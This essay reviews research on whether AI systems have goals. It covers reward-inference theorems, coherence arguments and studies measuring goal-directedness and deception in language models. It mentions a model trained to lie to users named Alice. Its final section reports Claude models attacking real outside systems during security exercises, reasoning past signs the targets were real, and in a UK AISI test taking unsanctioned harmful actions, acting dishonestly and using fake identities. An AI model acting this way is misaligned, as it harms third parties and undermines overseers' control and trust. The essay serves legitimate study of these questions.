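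Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. A few extra lines can compute the policy from any such pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs are almost that simple. One combines a reward for doing whatever the policy dictates with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, which implies that people want exactly what they do and never make a mistake. The opposite of a sensible account is also about as simple as the original, because two minus signs turn "she wants this and pursues it imperfectly" into "she wants the reverse and pursues that backward".

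Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person's behavior must be longer than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of behavior would include every price that people offered, but not how much of each price was a mistake. An account's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

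People do guess each other's wants, and their guesses often agree. The paper concludes that they must share "normative assumptions", which they can't get from observation alone. The experiments with spoiled food make one such assumption, that a rat that got sick after eating pellets no longer wants them. Without it, a rat that keeps pressing the lever might be acting out of habit or might still want the pellets. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues raised the same doubt about volunteers and their snacks.

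The theorem is about evidence from behavior. Someone who could read Ana's brain as we can read the robot's program would have more evidence, but would still have to decide which part of the brain to count as the reward.

### A badly designed maximizer

Stuart Armstrong applied this kind of thinking to Yvain's robot in *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), which quotes the robot post. He granted that "behavior-executor" is one way to describe the machine. But he argued that if its makers had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it in various scenarios for blasting blue objects, it would seem to be a rather badly designed utility-maximizer that was meant to minimize blue.

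The two robots could have identical policies, so Armstrong's description depends on facts about how the robot came to exist. Yvain also used such facts when he said that the goal belonged to Homeland Security. He and Armstrong disagree about whether a goal that the designers had in mind and tried to train into the machine also belongs to the machine.

Armstrong was mainly interested in repairing the robot. He thought that telling its makers to design it better was like telling AI researchers to program a friendly AI perfectly. He proposed instead that the robot should improve its own reward function as it learns. If it discovered holograms, for instance, it would have to work out what its training had been for. He used the term "model splintering" for cases where a concept that worked in a simple model of the world becomes ambiguous in a better one, as "blue object" does in the hologram room.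 He stressed that an ordinary reinforcement learner wouldn't improve its reward function by itself and that designers would have to build the ability in. He later described the post as more an idea for an approach than a worked-out theory.

### The utility function that fits everything

Many arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous have relied on coherence theorems. According to these theorems, anyone whose choices obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximizing expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives an example of how someone with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Someone prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. Starting with an apple, they will pay a cent to swap it for a quince, another cent to swap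 that for a pear, and a third to get an apple back, which leaves them where they started but three cents poorer.

A superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't let anyone exploit it like this, so it should look like a maximizer of expected utility. Many people concluded that it would then pursue some goal relentlessly, with terrible results if the goal were even slightly wrong. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah denies that this conclusion follows, pointing out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. He doesn't mention Yvain or the blue robot, and he credits the construction of such a function to an earlier paper.

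The construction is easy for the blue robot. The utility function assigns 1 to every possible history of the world in which the robot follows its program at every step, and 0 to every other history. The robot always follows its program, so it always scores 1, the highest possible score, and is therefore a perfect utility-maximizer.

Shah's own version gives a point for each step at which the agent does what its policy dictates. A commenter who had co-written the earlier paper pointed out that this can fail if the agent can stop running. Suppose the robot's program leads it off a cliff at step 5, after which it scores nothing. It would score 5 points, but a robot that broke the program once to avoid the cliff and then followed it for 95 more steps would score 99. Giving 0 to any history that departs from the policy even once removes the problem. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming an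 agent that runs forever.

A different utility function might subtract one point for each blue object in the room. In the hologram room, it gives −1 if the robot fires at the hologram and 0 if the robot destroys the projector. Yvain's robot always fires at the hologram and gets the lower score, so the blue-counting function is wrong about it. No behavior could contradict the other function, because we had to know what the robot would do before we could write it down. Like Yvain's overfitted curve, that function makes separate provision for every situation. It is also, in effect, the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd account of people who want exactly what they do.

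Shah's other examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". He considers neither goal-directed, though he admits he is relying on intuition rather than a formal definition. He also imagines an agent that predicts the future very accurately but whose predictions don't affect its actions. This example closely resembles the blue robot's clever side module, which Yvain had described seven years earlier.

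The theorems would rule out more if they restricted utility functions to snapshots of the world, such as the number of blue objects at a given moment. But the best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, works for any set of outcomes, including whole histories. Shah wanted a separate reason to expect that an AI would care only about snapshots. He did think that an AI with a utility function written explicitly in its code would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write out is probably fairly simple. Yvain's contrast between the two machines relied on the same kind of evidence.

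### Pressure toward coherence

Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that Shah had asked what the theorems logically imply, when the important question is what they make more likely. She also argued that a system can look consistent from the outside while its actual preferences conflict. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy sitting there. The second couple is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we should expect the second to drive off eventually.

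In her AI example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, $1 more than at first, and can't attend the classes. Some utility function ranks this sequence of purchases above all others. But if the assistant really cares about gym access and the user's money, it has wasted money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to make a system more goal-directed in Shah's sense, since a system that works toward something one day and against it the next achieves little.

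She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. According to AI Impacts, the pressure has an effect only if a system can detect the conflict, has enough at stake to bother, wants to avoid the loss, and can alter its own preferences. Yvain's Bob, who revises his two prison sentences when he sees them together, meets these conditions reasonably well. The blue robot meets none of them and has no preferences that could conflict.

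In the LessWrong comments on Grace's post, Richard Ngo questioned her use of internal preferences. In a footnote, she suggests that they are a tendency to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across many circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this defines preferences by behavior, so someone still has to infer them from behavior, and Shah's objection still applies. The gym example avoids this difficulty only because Grace tells us what the assistant cares about. An observer who saw just the three purchases couldn't tell whether the assistant was wasting money or enjoyed agreeing to offers.

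### What the theorems were for

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Shah's post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2018, agreed that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behavior. But Kosoy thought Shah had misread his main target, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as assuming that an agent was goal-directed and using the theorems to show that expected utility was the right way to model it. Kosoy added that this doesn't tell us much, and that researchers need better theorems with more realistic assumptions.

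Kosoy also doubted that we could do without goal-directed AI, because protecting the world from dangerous systems would take sophisticated long-term plans. Shah answered that a system can plan without being goal-directed, as Google Maps does when it finds a route. Kosoy found the comparison unhelpful, since Google Maps works within a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently good model would show that money and computing power are useful for almost any purpose.

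About a year after his post, Shah wrote that he still stood by its main argument but thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents. He had become more optimistic that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, could produce very capable AI. This made goal-directed systems seem more likely to him, though it wasn't clear to him that the method would lead to them. He argued that the case for AI risk depends on such claims about what people will build and how, and that the theorems only describe how a goal-directed agent should think.

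In 2026 a commenter who had written about coherence before objected that Shah's argument misses how training works. Training that grades an AI on later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles, just as evolution did in animals. One can always invent a utility function that assigns value to circular trades for their own sake, but training would eliminate an AI that acted on it. Another commenter replied that this argument is valid and is the kind of extra premise Shah had asked for. The case for danger needs one argument that an AI will care about outcomes and another that caring about outcomes is dangerous. The first can come from facts about training but not from the theorems.

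This is a better argument than the one from the theorems alone, but it leaves open which outcomes the AI will care about. If trainers reward every reduction in blue but use only solid objects, a robot that runs Yvain's program will get as much reward as one that really tries to minimize blue. Training will favor the second robot only if some of the rooms contain projectors.

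## Testing language models for goals

Since 2024, several research groups have tried to measure whether AI systems pursue goals. Most study large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They address Yvain's question, but they draw on machine learning and Dennett's intentional stance, and none presents its work as a reply to Yvain.

### A score for goals

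MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They imagine a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. They ask how much better we can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it is after the cheese than by guessing at random. In slightly simplified notation, their score is:

MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

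Here π is the mouse's actual policy, and U is the utility function we are testing. D is a decision, Pa is the information used to make it, such as the smell of the cheese, and n is the number of options. The predictor π′ favors options with higher utility and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula averages over what the mouse does, sums over its decisions, and uses whichever strength of preference best fits its behavior, so a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing cheese.

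If the mouse goes toward the cheese 90% of the time, the best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.9, and its average log-probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325. A random guess between two options gets ln 0.5, or −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this but leave it out for simplicity.

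The blue robot shows what the score can and can't detect. Say it visits ten rooms, and in each one it can fire at a blue patch or at a gray machine. It always fires at the patch. In nine rooms the patch is a solid object, and in the tenth it is a hologram and the machine is the projector. We test two utility functions, one that gives a point for hitting whatever looks blue and one that gives a point for reducing the blue in the room. In the nine solid rooms both functions recommend the same shot, so both score 0.69. In the tenth, the second function recommends shooting the projector. The robot has now followed it in nine rooms out of ten, so its score drops to 0.37, while the first function stays at 0.69. (If every room held a hologram, "reduces blue" would climb back to 0.69, because the robot would look like a devoted protector of blue.)

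MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behavior only in the situations tested. They suggest that deliberately changing those situations, as the hologram does, might separate true goals from goals that merely fit the behavior. They answer Shah's point that any behavior maximizes some utility function by defining utility over things other than the system's own actions, such as the state of the room. "Hits whatever looks blue" nearly breaks this rule because it almost restates the robot's program. The rule matters even more for a chatbot, whose actions are the text it produces. Any fixed pattern of text perfectly achieves the goal of producing that text, so a score based on the text alone would be uninformative.

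### Effort and ability

A low score on a task could mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it lacks the ability to achieve it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, including Shah (2025), tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities toward a goal it has been given. Their score is the system's improvement over random play divided by the largest improvement its abilities would allow. If random play builds a 15 cm tower, a model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and the model builds 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

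The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only for the height of one block and recorded its errors. To estimate how well the model's abilities would allow it to do on the tower task, they simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it thought were tallest. Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

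The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Each model had 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring out its full abilities.

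Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it. Everitt and colleagues get around this by assuming that models do their best on short tasks. If a model was also careless when it measured a single block, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and its score would be too high. They checked one other explanation, that models simply get worse as a conversation grows longer. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within one long conversation, the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task alone.

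A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Companies may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage them from measuring the same block a tenth time. Everitt and colleagues make this point, and compare such behavior to an animal saving energy while it looks for food.

### Inside one model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a language model, as Yvain does with his robot. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal workings are open to anyone. The model was given a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. On 7 × 7 grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, so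 the model wasn't just following a habit such as going right.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. This looks like a small piece of behavior-execution, with the key in place of the color blue. But the model left the key alone in the other 83% of runs, so the key only biases behavior that mostly leads to the goal.

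To see what the model represented, the team trained probes, small programs meant to read information from the numbers passing through a model. The best probe correctly identified what was in about 70% of the squares. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was poor at locating walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the imprecise map that the probe recovered. The researchers conclude that many of the model's mistakes happened because it represented the grid poorly, rather than because it lacked goal-directedness.

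That conclusion is plausible but shaky. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move has a fair chance of fitting a blurred map by luck. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did, at about 87% versus 82% across grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to choose a single square for the goal when the model's representation of the goal's location is fuzzy.

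A probe can show that a model contains information about the goal without showing that the model uses it, which is the question Yvain's side module raises. Arghal and colleagues tried replacing parts of the model's internal state with states from grids where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once. They describe the causal link between the information and the moves as an open challenge.

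### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They begin by changing MacDermott's mouse example. In one version there is no cheese, so a mouse that is wandering looks the same as one searching for cheese. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

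The formula works for all three. If every move has the same result, the utility function favors none of them, the best predictor is a random guess, and the score is 0. The stone has only one option, which anyone can predict, so it also scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede this, but reply that every possible behavior would then score 0, making all of them equally goal-directed. That is true, but it does little harm if we read the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do. A hungry mouse searching an empty maze scores 0 because nothing it does there can show what it is looking for.

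The point about how finely we specify a goal is much better. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It might or might not accept mozzarella, or cheese it could only eat tomorrow. Each description adds or drops a condition, but they all predict the same moves in a grid with one piece of cheddar. "Reduces blue" and "shoots what looks blue" differ in the same way. We can separate any two such descriptions by building a room where they predict different behavior, much as the experiments with spoiled food did for rats. But there will always be more pairs than we can test.

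I would not conclude from this that goals are only in the eye of the beholder.

Two people who agree on the rooms and the utility functions will calculate the same score, and the hologram room rules out "reduces blue" for everyone. But the observer chooses which descriptions to compare, so a claim that a system has a goal should name the alternatives that testing has ruled out.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can perform the same task. But networks that only sort points into two groups aren't pursuing an outcome in any ordinary sense. Arghal and colleagues also later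 got a good deal of information from a model's activity while it worked, which is easier to interpret than its weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last mouse example is harder to answer. Two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and one of them walks away from it. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To score its behavior, we need to know what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what the other mouse expects of it, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Language models usually present the same problem, because they increasingly work alongside people and other models. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how groups of agents behave in realistic simulations, without first assigning each agent a goal.

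### Why animals are easier

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind accept the intentional stance but find it harder to apply to language models than to animals. They wanted to test tools for detecting AI deception. Such tests require examples where a model is definitely trying to deceive someone, and they concluded that researchers don't yet have enough of these examples.

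Smith and colleagues reason from beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of these, we can often work out the third. We can see an animal's actions and make a good guess at its desires, since most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate, and from these we can infer its beliefs. With a language model, we don't know what the desires are, or whether there are any. Its apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt, and it may treat a description of a situation as a cue to role-play. In a plain conversation it only produces text, so we can't check whether its actions match its words. They think models that write software or use other tools may be easier to study because those models also take actions that can be compared with what they say.

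Smith and colleagues argue against the idea that a model wants to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. They make the same comparison to evolution as Yvain, noting that animals don't think about maximizing their genetic fitness.

Smith and colleagues also draw a distinction close to the one between goals and behavior-execution. A dog whines at the door, its owner lets it out, and it plays in the garden. The dog may have been trying to convince the owner that it needed the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines in the same way when the owner is plainly skeptical, the second explanation becomes more plausible. Researchers have also trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. Smith and colleagues think this model is probably producing a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. A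 comparable test would change what the model has reason to think about Alice, but we would then have to know whether the model had changed its beliefs or begun playing a different role.

### Wrong in the same way or in different ways

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoid asking what a model wants and look at the pattern of its mistakes. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a "hot mess" should fail differently from one attempt to the next. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

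error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that always picks the same wrong answer gets 0, and one whose errors come entirely from variance gets 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended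 to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

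The measure is less informative about goals than that forecast suggests, because a system without goals can err as consistently as one that has them. Yvain's robot fires at the hologram ten times out of ten, so its error has no variance and its incoherence is 0. By this standard it perfectly fits the description of a system pursuing the wrong objective, though it has no objective.

High incoherence can also be a sign of success. In the programming tasks, a model either passes or fails each test. If it passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence on that test is p. A model that passes nine times out of ten has an incoherence of 0.9, while one that passes once in ten has an incoherence of 0.1. This doesn't explain the result for longer attempts, where accuracy was similar, but it does mean that "more incoherent" can sound worse than it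 is.

Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They say that if training did reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Their experiments therefore leave out the case that worries people most, a capable system trained toward a slightly wrong target.

### Motives from the record

Anthropic had to attribute motives to its Claude models after they broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four such cases. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

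In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The models had often written this in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. This is close to Yvain's view of Wanda's explanation for running from the wasp.

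Two explanations fit the original record. A model might have been unwilling to harm anyone but convinced that nothing was real, or it might have given little weight to harm and reasoned its way to that convenient belief. Anthropic tried to determine which was correct by changing the evidence and rerunning the models from the same point.

The most serious case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies classed 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its steps. At one decision point, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way.

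So far this looks like the side module, which learns what a projector is while the laser keeps firing, but the model's behavior did depend on what it had read. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was live and on the public internet, the model stopped using its original route in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. However, the model's own recent activity could quickly outweigh an instruction. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

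Anthropic inferred two faults: biased reasoning, which favored whatever allowed the task to continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents, or tried to hide what they had done. The inference of recklessness is stronger because it rests mainly on how the models acted when the evidence changed. It is harder to tell whether the biased reasoning was sincere. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal state gave only weak evidence of a mismatch between that state and the model's words, and the company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

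The finding about concealment covers only those four incidents. In nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported that the model acted dishonestly and used fake identities in that test.
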